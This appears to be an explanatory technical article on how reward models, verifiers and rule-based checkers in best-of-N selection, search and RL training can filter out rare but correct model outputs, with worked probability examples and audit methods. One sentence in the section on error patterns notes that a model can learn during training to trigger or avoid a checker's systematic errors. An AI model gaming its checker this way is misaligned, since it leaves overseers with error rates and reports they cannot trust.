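# Do learned scorers filter out rare but correct AI outputs?

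## How a scorer chooses among candidate outputs

Many AI systems produce an answer in two stages. A *generator*, usually a large language model, writes multiple candidate answers. A *scorer* then rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated ones. The scorer can be another language model or a few lines of code that compare a number with an answer key. Developers use this arrangement to choose which answer a user sees, to guide a search through partial solutions, and to decide which outputs to train a model to produce more often.

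Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a geometry problem. Fifteen use coordinates and make an algebra mistake. The other reflects a point across a line, a method this model uses perhaps once in several hundred attempts, and reaches the correct answer in four lines. The scorer ranks this solution ninth. A system that keeps only the top candidate returns a wrong answer, and even a system that keeps the top eight discards the correct solution.

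In a second version of the example, several of the coordinate solutions are also correct, and the scorer gives the best of them 0.96 and the reflection 0.93. Both ratings are sound, but the selection rule still discards the reflection because it keeps only one answer. A better scorer would save the reflection in the first version, where the scorer made an error, but not in the second, where the selection rule alone caused the loss. The two causes therefore need to be treated separately wherever the evidence allows it.

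A scorer can also rank a rare correct output first. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a solution to the problem "simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°", which the generator, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, solved in 0.1% of its attempts. The solution needs several trigonometric identities in an order that is far from obvious. The scorer ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860 attempts, though the example was picked by hand to illustrate a success. Outputs also often look odd because they are wrong, and a scorer is then right to mark them down. If a scorer rejects an unusual correct output but keeps another correct one, the user may lose nothing. The loss is serious when the unusual output was the only correct one, when people want variety for its own sake, or when the scores are used in training and the generator then writes fewer such outputs.

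### What each kind of scorer learns from

The simplest scorer, a *rule-based checker*, involves no learning. It extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, runs a program against a set of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Whoever writes the rules and the answer key determines how it behaves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters, which may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

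Checking a final answer directly requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new question. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, therefore trained a scorer on problems with known answers and applied it to new ones. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. This second model is called an *outcome verifier* or outcome reward model (ORM). *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes its output as p = ORM(q, x), where p is the probability that response x to question q has the correct final answer.

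Labels of this sort depend only on the final answer, so an unusual method that reaches the right number gets the same label as the textbook method, and so does a flawed argument that reaches it by luck. But the training examples come from the generator, so methods it rarely uses are also rare in the training data. If a method appears once in a thousand attempts and the developers draw 100 samples per problem, the training data will contain, on average, one example of it for every ten problems. The verifier may still rate such a method highly, but only by generalising from other solutions.

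A *process reward model* estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, given the question and the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on about 800,000 human labels covering 75,000 solutions. Labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and "neutral" could include a poor suggestion that was still technically valid. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one path. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying its step probabilities, which they note slightly disfavours solutions with more steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while twenty give 0.67, so a correct but roundabout argument can score lower than a short one even when its steps are rated just as highly.

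Human step labels are expensive. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe a common substitute in which the generator writes several continuations from each step, and the step's label depends on how many reach the correct answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, while a "soft" label is the fraction that do. Both labels measure the generator's success in continuing from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. If the first step of the reflection argument is valid but only one of eight continuations reaches the correct answer, its soft label is 0.125.

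The scorers so far aim at correctness. A *preference reward model* predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt to rank. One such ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. For each pair, training lowers the loss

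−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response, y_l the other one, r the model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) a function that turns a gap between scores into a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins 73% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The model then scores A above B for every reader, including the 30% who would have chosen B.

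Finally, a developer can ask a general-purpose language model to rate the candidates, which is known as *language model as judge*. The judge receives the question, the candidate and often a list of criteria, and writes a verdict. If the judge has not been trained for this task, its standards come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Pan and colleagues also describe an intermediate design, in which the score is the probability the model assigns to a word such as "yes".

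### Three places where scores select

In *best-of-N* selection, the generator writes N complete answers, the scorer rates each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *V-STaR* (2024) calls the same procedure best-of-k. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used 100 candidates; Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860. The system discards every other answer, even a correct one ranked second. Selection does not change the generator, which can produce a discarded solution again in a later run.

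Search methods apply the scorer earlier, before solutions are complete. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes a simple version called *step-level beam search*. With K = 16 and b = 4, the generator writes 16 candidate first steps. The scorer rates them, and the system keeps the best 4 and discards the other 12. The generator then writes K/b = 4 different next steps from each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again, and the cycle repeats until the surviving solutions are complete. Discarding partial solutions is called *pruning*. A correct solution must rank among the top four at every step, including the early ones, when there is little evidence yet that an unusual plan will work. A pruned solution also leaves no final answer to check.

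The scorer in such a search can be one of two types. A process reward model estimates whether the latest step is correct. An outcome value model, the other type that Yu and colleagues use, estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer from that step. A correct first step can therefore score high on the first model and low on the second if the generator seldom completes the solution from there.

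Training on the scores changes the generator itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), as Ouyang and colleagues carried it out, contractors first wrote model answers, and the developers fine-tuned a language model to imitate them. They then fitted a preference reward model to the rankings. In the last stage the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the quantity

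r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, π₀(y|x) is that response's probability before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Raising a response's probability from 30% to 60% incurs a penalty of 0.7β, while raising it from 0.1% to 10% incurs 4.6β, so a rare response needs a much larger reward before training will make it common.

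*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the preference model with an automatic check, which typically pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Developers often combine it with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, the checker assigns the rewards r_1, …, r_G, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for each response:

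A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In the geometry problem, the reflection might be the only correct answer among 16. If the checker accepts it, its advantage is +3.87 and that of each wrong answer is −0.26, which pushes the model strongly towards the rare method. If the checker rejects it, all 16 rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

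If eight coordinate solutions are also correct and the scorer accepts all nine, each gets +0.88. The reflection is reinforced as strongly as any other correct answer, but the coordinate method is reinforced eight times. If the scorer wrongly rejects the reflection, the eight coordinate solutions get +1 each and the reflection gets −1, the same as the wrong answers. Best-of-N only leaves a rejected solution unused, but this training makes the model less likely to produce it again.

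### Two kinds of error, and two patterns

A *false negative* is a correct output that the scorer rejects or ranks too low to be kept, and a *false positive* is an incorrect output that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi write the false negative rate as P(rejected | correct) and the false positive rate as P(accepted | incorrect). Both rates depend on what the designer means by "correct". For example, a flawed argument that ends with the right number is a correct output if only the final answer counts, but accepting it is a false positive if the reasoning has to be valid.

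The pattern of a scorer's errors matters as much as their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on the question or on anything else about the output. To study systematic errors, they rigged an arithmetic checker. One version rejected correct answers in English, another rejected correct answers that used a common way of typesetting formulas, and a third accepted anything that contained the word "python".

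Suppose 95 of 100 correct outputs are routine and 5 are unusual, and a scorer rejects 5 of the 100. If its errors are random, each output, routine or unusual, has a 95% chance of being accepted. If it rejects exactly the 5 unusual ones, the overall false negative rate is still 5%, but the rate for unusual outputs is 100%. More sampling helps only in the first case. Even a scorer that rejects half of all correct outputs at random will accept at least one of four correct attempts 94% of the time. A scorer that always rejects a certain format will reject every output in that format, however many are sampled.

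As Egashira and colleagues point out, a model can learn during training to trigger or avoid a checker's systematic errors, and the checker's error rates then change. A low false negative rate at the end of training may therefore mean only that the model has stopped writing the kind of correct answer that the checker rejects. Audits of individual scorers show that they do reject some correct answers, and which ones.

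### How often a rare output is there to be selected

No scorer can keep an output that the generator never wrote. The usual measure of what was available is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For the tangent problem, p was 0.001, so 16 attempts would contain at least one correct solution 1.6% of the time, 100 attempts 9.5%, and 1,860 attempts 84%. A scorer is therefore unlikely to have a rare solution to choose unless the sample is large.

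The average of pass@k over a set of problems is also called *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Pass@k has to be computed for each problem before averaging. If a model always solves one problem and never solves another, coverage is 50% for every k, but putting the average success rate of 0.5 into the pass@k formula would give 94% at k = 4.

Neither measure depends on which correct answer the model produces. Suppose a model solves a problem in half its attempts, and 1% of all its attempts solve it by an unusual method. Pass@16 is above 99.99%, but the chance that the 16 attempts include the unusual solution is 15%. If that 1% fell to zero and the usual method made up the difference, pass@16 would not change.

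### What counts as unusual but correct

An output is "unusual" here if the generator seldom produces it, though a person might find it ordinary. A *rare valid output* is an unusual output that is correct or acceptable. "Correct" is harder to define, and it means something different for refusals, interpretations and creative solutions.

A *justified refusal* is a response that declines to answer, or admits to not knowing, when that is the right thing to do. Sometimes this can be checked. For example, if a researcher removes a necessary number from a word problem, the correct reply is that the question cannot be answered. For harmful requests, the right response depends on a policy about which people disagree. The scorer's training data may also favor answering over refusing. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful,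 and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. An ordinary answer checker gives a refusal zero, the same as a wrong guess, because it contains no final answer to match.

A *minority interpretation* is a reading of an ambiguous request, or a judgement of taste, that a smaller group of people holds for good reason. There is usually no answer key to check it against. The contractors whose rankings trained Ouyang and colleagues' reward model agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they were told to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They hadn't written the prompts themselves, so a response that most of them ranked low could have been what the user wanted. Whether its low score is a false negative depends on whose judgement is taken as the standard.

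*Creative solutions* include an unfamiliar proof, a surprising move in a game, or a program built on an idea that the generator rarely uses. Mathematics and programming offer the clearest test of whether a scorer wrongly rejects such solutions, because a proof checker or a good set of tests can establish that an unusual solution works. For a short story, both "creative" and "correct" depend on readers' opinions, so a scorer that gives an odd story a low score may be making an error or may be reflecting the taste of the people who trained it.

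## What probability theory predicts for rare correct outputs

Suppose that 30% of a generator's outputs for some problem are correct and of a common type, 3% are correct and of a rare type, and 67% are wrong. A binary scorer accepts 90% of the common correct outputs, 50% of the rare correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 outputs this gives:

| | Generated | Acceptance rate | Accepted |
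|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 300 | 0.9 | 270 |
| Rare correct | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Wrong | 670 | 0.1 | 67 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 352 |

Accuracy rises from 33% to 81% (285 of 352), while the rare type falls from 9.1% of correct outputs (30 of 330) to 5.3% (15 of 285). Its share of all outputs still rises, from 3% to 4.3%, because the scorer rejects a larger fraction of wrong outputs than of rare correct ones. A user who receives one accepted output is therefore more likely to see the rare type than without the scorer. If the scorer accepted both correct types at a rate of 0.9, that chance would be 7.4%.

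Selection multiplied the odds of rare against common correct outputs by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. This ratio does not depend on how rare the type is, so a type that makes up one output in 10,000 would lose the same fraction of its odds. If the scorer accepted both types equally often, the odds would not change, however strict the scorer was. In this model, the relative loss comes entirely from the scorer's errors. Rarity matters only if it makes those errors more likely, for instance because the scorer's training data contained few such outputs.

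Rejecting rare correct outputs barely changes accuracy, which would be 80.1% if the scorer rejected all of them and 81.6% if it accepted 90%. The effect is larger on problems where the common method fails. If the generator solves a problem only by the rare method, in 3% of its attempts, accuracy among accepted outputs is 13% when the scorer accepts the rare method half the time and 22% when it accepts it 90% of the time.

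Generating more candidates does not restore the mix. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact success rate of a system that generates N candidates and returns a random one of those the scorer accepts. If an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability c, and accepted at all with probability s, the system returns a correct answer with probability

(c/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

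In the example, c is 0.285 and s is 0.352, so the success rate rises from 28.5% at N = 1 to 67% at N = 4 and levels off at 81%. The rate for the rare type rises in the same proportion, from 1.5% to a limit of 4.3%, so the rare type makes up 5.3% of correct answers at every N.

The formula assumes that attempts at the same problem are independent and have the same success rate. Like pass@k, it must be applied to each problem before averaging. In Iyengar's data, the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds in 27% of its attempts at MATH, a collection of competition problems. Applying the formula to that average predicts that ten attempts will solve 96% of the problems, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Scorer errors also cluster. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though shared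 difficulty may explain part of it.

Arithmetic of this kind predicts real gains. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested it on 144 pairs of models, with one model solving problems and the other verifying the answers. The solver wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The improvement predicted from a single round of verification tracked the measured improvement, more closely at ten attempts than at three. This supports the formula for overall accuracy, but the comparison does not distinguish between types of correct answer.

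### When the highest score wins

Most reward models give a continuous score, and best-of-N keeps only the highest-scoring output. The result therefore depends on how often each type of output scores high enough to be selected.

Let the scores of common correct outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let rare correct outputs score half a standard deviation lower on average with the same spread. This is a mild handicap, since a rare output still beats a common one in 36% of head-to-head comparisons. But the highest of 100 common scores averages 2.51, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. At a winning score t, the odds of a rare output against a common one are the original odds multiplied by

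exp(−0.5t − 0.125),

which is about 0.25 for N = 100 and 0.13 for N = 10,000. A type that started as 9.1% of the correct outputs would supply about 2.5% of the correct winners in the first case and 1.3% in the second.

Now let the rare outputs keep their lower mean but have a spread of 1.5. The multiplier becomes

(1/1.5) · exp(t²/2 − (t + 0.5)²/4.5),

and the effect reverses once N is large enough:

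| N | Average winning score | Multiplier, spread 1 | Multiplier, spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.13 | 16.5 |

With the wider spread, the same scorer disfavours the rare type at N = 4, is neutral at N = 16, and favours the rare type about sixteenfold at N = 10,000. These figures assume independent, normally distributed scores, ignore wrong outputs, and take the winning score from the common type alone, which is reasonable when rare outputs are few. The results depend on the tails of the score distributions, which may be quite different in practice.

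A wider spread might come from noisier estimates. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models hiring from two groups of applicants with the same distribution of true quality. The evaluator's estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. If fewer than half of the applicants can be chosen, picking those with the highest estimates selects a larger fraction of the noisier group, because large overestimates are more common there. Best-of-N chooses one candidate in N, so it could favour unusual outputs if the reward model's scores for them are noisier.

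An erratic scorer would also favour unusual wrong outputs. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the accuracy of top-score selection approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. If most of the unusual outputs there are wrong, the erratic scorer makes the system worse, even though it lets more rare correct outputs through.

An evaluator who knows how noisy each estimate is should move the noisier ones further toward the average. If true quality has mean 0 and variance 1, the formula in Emelianov and colleagues turns an estimate of 2 into an expected quality of 1.6 when the noise has variance 0.25, but only 1.0 when it has variance 1. Selecting on these corrected values takes *fewer* candidates from the noisier group whenever places are scarce. A verifier trained to output the probability that an answer is correct plausibly behaves more like this evaluator than like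 one who ignores noise. If it has little evidence about an unusual method, its best prediction is close to the average for such outputs, and an average score rarely beats 99 others. Better calibration could therefore raise accuracy and still make rare correct outputs less likely to be selected.

So the direction of the effect depends on the mean and spread of the scores, and on N. If an audit finds that a scorer rates unusual correct answers lower on average, it has established only the difference in means.

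### Pruning at every step

A search that prunes partial solutions applies its scorer many times to the same line of reasoning. If correct solutions of one type survive each of 30 steps with probability 0.95, about 21% (0.95^30) reach the end. If solutions of a more familiar type survive each step with probability 0.99, about 74% reach the end. The ratio of the first type to the second therefore falls to 0.29 times its starting value, although their survival rates at each step differ by only four percentage points.

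Multiplying the probabilities assumes that survival at each step is independent of earlier steps. Errors may instead depend on a lasting feature of the solution, such as its plan. If the scorer rejects 5% of the plans as soon as they appear and never rejects the rest, 95% of the solutions reach the end rather than 21%. The search may also keep several partial solutions of the same type. If it keeps two whose survival is independent, the chance that at least one survives the 30 steps rises from 21% to 38%. The increase would be much smaller if both shared a first step that the scorer might reject.

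To keep at least 95% of a type of output over 30 independent steps, a search can lose only about 0.17% of it at each step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses the same principle in an algorithm that samples a solution one step at a time, guided by an estimate of how promising each continuation is. A sampler that judges only finished solutions has an error allowance of ε, while the step-by-step version has ε/H at each of its H steps. A process reward model that looks accurate on single steps may therefore be far too inaccurate for a long search.

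### Do false negatives only slow the search down?

There is an argument that these losses matter little. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a theorem about best-of-N with a scorer that answers only yes or no. Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, a the scorer's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The theorem has two parts:

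- If a > 0 and b = 0, accuracy approaches p / (p + (1 − p)a) as N grows, which is below 1.
- If a = 0 and b < 1, accuracy approaches 1.

A scorer with no false positives accepts only correct answers, so the system can generate candidates until the scorer accepts one. If each candidate has a probability p = 0.33 of being correct and the scorer makes no errors, 12 attempts give a 99% chance of success. If the scorer wrongly rejects half of the correct answers, reaching the same chance takes 26 attempts. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only delay convergence while false positives cap performance, and that developers should concentrate on reducing false positives.

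Each half of the theorem sets the other error to zero, however, and real scorers make both. The general expression, which follows from the precision formula in the paper's own appendix, is

ceiling = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.33 and a = 0.1, the ceiling is 83% if b = 0, 71% if b = 0.5, and 33% if b = 0.9, which is no better than a random output. The ceiling depends on the two errors only through the ratio a/(1 − b), so halving the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts lowers it exactly as much as doubling the false positive rate. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already modelled the two errors together, with separate success rates for easy and hard tasks. The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters because false negatives lower the ceiling more when correct answers are scarce. At p = 0.05, going from b = 0 to b = 0.5 cuts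 the ceiling from 34% to 21%.

In the theorem, any correct answer also counts as a success. Even if a is zero and accuracy approaches 100%, each type's share of the winners depends on how often the scorer accepts that type and does not change with N. In the opening example, the rare type would make up 5.3% of the correct answers whether there were ten candidates or ten million. "Only slower" is true for someone who collects accepted outputs until a rare one turns up, which takes about 67 attempts on average instead of 33, but not for a system that returns one answer and stops.

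If a scorer always rejects a type of output, that type will never be selected, however large N is. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such a case in a widely used evaluation program. The program's default check for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, looks for a number after the words "The answer is" and marks many correct answers in other forms as wrong.

Asking the scorer again may not help either. Iyengar models repeated calls by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance and taking a majority vote. If a rare correct output has a 40% chance at each call, a majority of nine calls accepts it only 27% of the time, while an output with a 90% chance becomes almost certain to pass. Voting also makes a wrong output more likely to pass if most calls accept it. On MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, a third of the wrong answers pass at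 least six of eight language-model judges. Voting there raised false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, so extra calls lowered the precision ceiling. Extra calls did not lower it on the science questions of GPQA.

Agrawal and colleagues retrained a process reward model to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones. On a benchmark of reasoning steps, its false positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while its false negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. This trade-off was good for accuracy: the ratio a/(1 − b) improved from 0.72 to 0.54, and the retrained model gave better results in best-of-N and guided search. But the model now rejects about three times as many correct steps, and the overall rates don't show whether these are a random sample or mostly unusual ones. If a search discarded every rejected step and the errors were independent, a correct ten-step solution would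 have survived about 65% of the time before retraining and 26% afterwards.

### The limit for scorers with continuous scores

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to scorers that output a number. It compares best-of-N with *rejection sampling*, which generates answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets in more correct answers and more wrong ones. The *ROC curve* plots this tradeoff as a function T(F), the largest fraction of correct answers that the scorer can accept while accepting a fraction F of wrong answers.

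They prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on this curve and on the generator's initial accuracy p. For best-of-N with N of at least 2 it equals

1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a random output falls below the threshold. For a perfect scorer, T(F) is 1 everywhere, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is pass@N from the previous section.

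As N grows, the top-scoring sample passes ever stricter thresholds, so best-of-N accuracy comes to depend only on the start of the ROC curve. If the curve leaves the origin with slope k, accuracy approaches pk/(pk + 1 − p), where p is the fraction of the generator's outputs that are correct. For p = 0.33 and k = 10, this limit is 83%. Rejection sampling has the same limit. If the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases), rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

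Best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% as N grows if some correct answers outscore every wrong one. These can be a small fraction of the correct answers. Suppose a scorer ranks 1% of the correct answers above everything else and scatters the other 99% at random among the wrong answers. With enough samples, best-of-N always picks from that 1%, so it is always right. The theorem therefore allows perfect accuracy even when every other correct type is lost.

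Dorner and colleagues also prove that results at small N cannot predict results at large N. For any best-of-N system whose accuracy levels off below 100%, other scorers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to a chosen N, after which their accuracy goes to 0% or to 100%. They checked the theory with Qwen and Llama models, sampling 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions. In one example, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. On the full test set, a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter verifier performed the same with few samples but differently with more. The proof concerns accuracy, but small N can also mislead about types. In the Gaussian example above, the multiplier is 0.67 at N = 4 and 2.1 at N = 100.

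### What training on the scores aims at

In RLHF, the previous section noted, training raises the reward minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), for moving away from the model's original probabilities π₀. The average of the log term over the new model's outputs is the *KL divergence* from the original model, and the whole scheme goes by the name of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The best possible distribution has a simple form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

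π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Dividing this expression for output 1 by the same expression for output 2 gives their new odds, which are the old odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

If two correct outputs receive the same reward, the factor is 1 and the odds between them do not change. A perfect checker that gives every correct answer a reward of 1 would therefore raise the shares of both types in the opening example, and as β approaches zero the rare one would go from 3% to 9.1% of all outputs. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) likewise finds that, at every level of reward, the optimum keeps the original model's proportions among equally rewarded outcomes.

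If the rewards differ, the odds of the lower-scored output shrink exponentially with the gap. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.5 multiplies those odds by e^−5, about 0.007, so a type that began as one in 11 correct outputs ends as about one in 1,500. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 split among raters produces a gap of 0.4, which is nearly as large.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude from these facts that with the weak penalties common in practice, such as β = 0.001, small differences in reward leave practically one solution. When rewards are equal, the trained model keeps the original model's preference for common solutions over rare ones, and lowering β does not change that. They therefore attribute diversity collapse to the objective rather than the training algorithm. Their remedy adds reward to good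 but improbable outputs. By the odds formula, a correct output ten times less likely than another needs a bonus of β ln 10, or 0.23 at β = 0.1, to become equally likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses nearly the same mathematics to conclude that the penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives every output some probability if the original model does. This is true but offers little protection, because an output whose probability falls to one in 1,500 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 16 samples. The remaining probability could matter if a later stage of training rewarded the output properly, whereas a hard filter would have left no probability to increase.

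Here, the effect of a scorer's errors depends on whether they repeat. Suppose the acceptance rates are the same as in the opening example, acceptance earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. If the scorer always gives the same output the same verdict, so that half of the rare correct outputs always pass and half always fail, the optimum is similar to the filter's result, with 81% accuracy and the rare type making up 5.3% of correct outputs. If the scorer makes a new random decision each time, an output's average reward equals its acceptance rate, which is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Accuracy at the optimum then rises to 99.9% because the random errors average out, but the rare type falls to 0.2% of correct outputs.

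These predictions describe where training would end if it reached the optimum. Only the KL penalty determines the proportions of equally rewarded answers, and its influence is weak when the penalty is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes training towards a single outcome and that the KL penalty only opposes this, so real training can lose a correct solution that would remain at the optimum.

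### How best-of-N compares with that optimum

Filtering answers and training on the same filter give the same mixture of types in one limiting case. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the reward is 1 above a score threshold and 0 below it, the KL-regularised optimum approaches the output of rejection sampling as β goes to zero. Both methods then exclude correct answers that the scorer puts below the threshold.

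Best-of-N differs because it uses only the order of the scores. Beirami and colleagues derive its exact output distribution for a model with finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores. If F(y) is the chance that a random output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an individually unlikely output by roughly n · F(y)^(n−1). With n = 100, an output at the 99th percentile of the scores becomes 37 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile 0.003 times as likely, however small the gap between their scores. In the previous section's geometry problem, the scorer gave a coordinate solution 0.96 and the reflection 0.93, so best-of-N always picks the coordinate solution over the reflection. The KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.1 would multiply the reflection's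 odds relative to the coordinate solution by 0.74. If the scorer gave both solutions 1, neither method would put the reflection at a disadvantage, provided that best-of-N breaks ties at random.

Researchers often use the KL divergence to summarise how far best-of-n moves a model, and many papers calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases and gives 3.6 at n = 100.

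They explain that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its original capabilities. But the measure is an average over outputs, and a rare type contributes very little to it. Deleting the 3% type in the opening example and scaling up everything else in proportion gives a KL divergence of −log 0.97, or about 0.03.

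## Ways to measure what selection has filtered out

In the previous section's opening example, the scorer rejected 648 of 1,000 outputs, and 45 of the 648 were correct. Someone who runs a real system does not know how many of the rejected outputs were correct. Complaints or later tests may show which accepted outputs were wrong, but normally no one checks the rejected ones again, and the system may not store them. A bank has the same problem with loans, because it learns which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

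Evaluators can therefore find false positives in a system's own records, but not false negatives. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is also of little help. In the example, it stays between 80% and 82% whether the scorer rejects every rare correct output or accepts nine in ten. To find out what selection removed, evaluators have to examine discarded outputs or compare the system's outputs with and without selection.

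### Comparing each type before and after

The most direct measure is the *survival ratio*, which is a type's share of the correct outputs after selection divided by its share before. A ratio of 1 means selection left the type's share unchanged. In the example, the rare type's share fell from 9.1% to 5.3%, a ratio of 0.58. Dividing the type's acceptance rate by the acceptance rate of all correct outputs (0.5/0.864) gives the same number. The 0.56 in the previous section is a ratio of odds instead of shares.

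Small counts make the ratio uncertain. If the scorer accepted 15 of 30 rare correct outputs, the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 33% to 67%. If the common type's rate is known to be 90%, the survival ratio could be between 0.37 and 0.74.

Pooling different problems can also produce a low ratio even when the scorer treats both types alike. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of correct outputs on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, regardless of type. The easy problems yield 900 correct outputs, 9 of them unusual, and the hard ones yield 100, 20 of them unusual. After scoring, the unusual type's share of correct outputs falls from 2.9% to 2.1%, a ratio of 0.73, although the ratio within each group is 1. An auditor should compute the ratio within problems, or at least within groups of similar difficulty.

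A low ratio doesn't show why the outputs disappeared. In best-of-N, checking which output won can help explain the loss. If a wrong answer beat the rare correct one, the scorer misranked them. If another correct answer won, the system could return only one, and a more accurate scorer might have made the same choice. The ratio can also hide losses between correct answers. When two correct types tie and the system picks between them at random, both ratios average 1 over many runs, but each run still discards one type.

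A related method breaks down the false negative rate by how often the generator produces the output:

P(rejected | correct, generator frequency in a given band).

The overall rejection rate in the example is 13.6%, but the rate is 10% for the common type and 50% for the rare one. An auditor who divides outputs into several bands by rarity can see whether rejection rises steadily as outputs become rarer or affects only one odd format.

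Rarity is hard to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, but long texts have tiny probabilities whatever they contain. A routine solution of 400 tokens (words or word pieces) with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A surprising argument of 40 tokens at 0.6 each comes to about 10⁻⁹, so by this measure the surprising argument is over a billion times more common. Grouping outputs by method and counting how often each method appears in a large sample works better. Even then, a method that the generator uses once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

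### Auditing the rejects

Both measures require knowing which rejected outputs were correct. Checking all of them is usually impractical, so an auditor checks a random sample. If none of n sampled rejects is correct, the 95% upper limit v on the share of rejects that are correct solves (1 − v)^n = 0.05, which gives roughly v = 3/n. For a sample of 600, that limit is about 0.5%.

This can still be a large loss. If the system rejected a million outputs, 0.5% would be 5,000 correct outputs. If it accepted 10,000 correct outputs over the same period, its false negative rate could be as high as 5,000/15,000, or 33%. A type that makes up one in 10,000 rejects would probably not appear in the sample at all. You would need to sample about 30,000 rejects for a 95% chance of seeing even one example.

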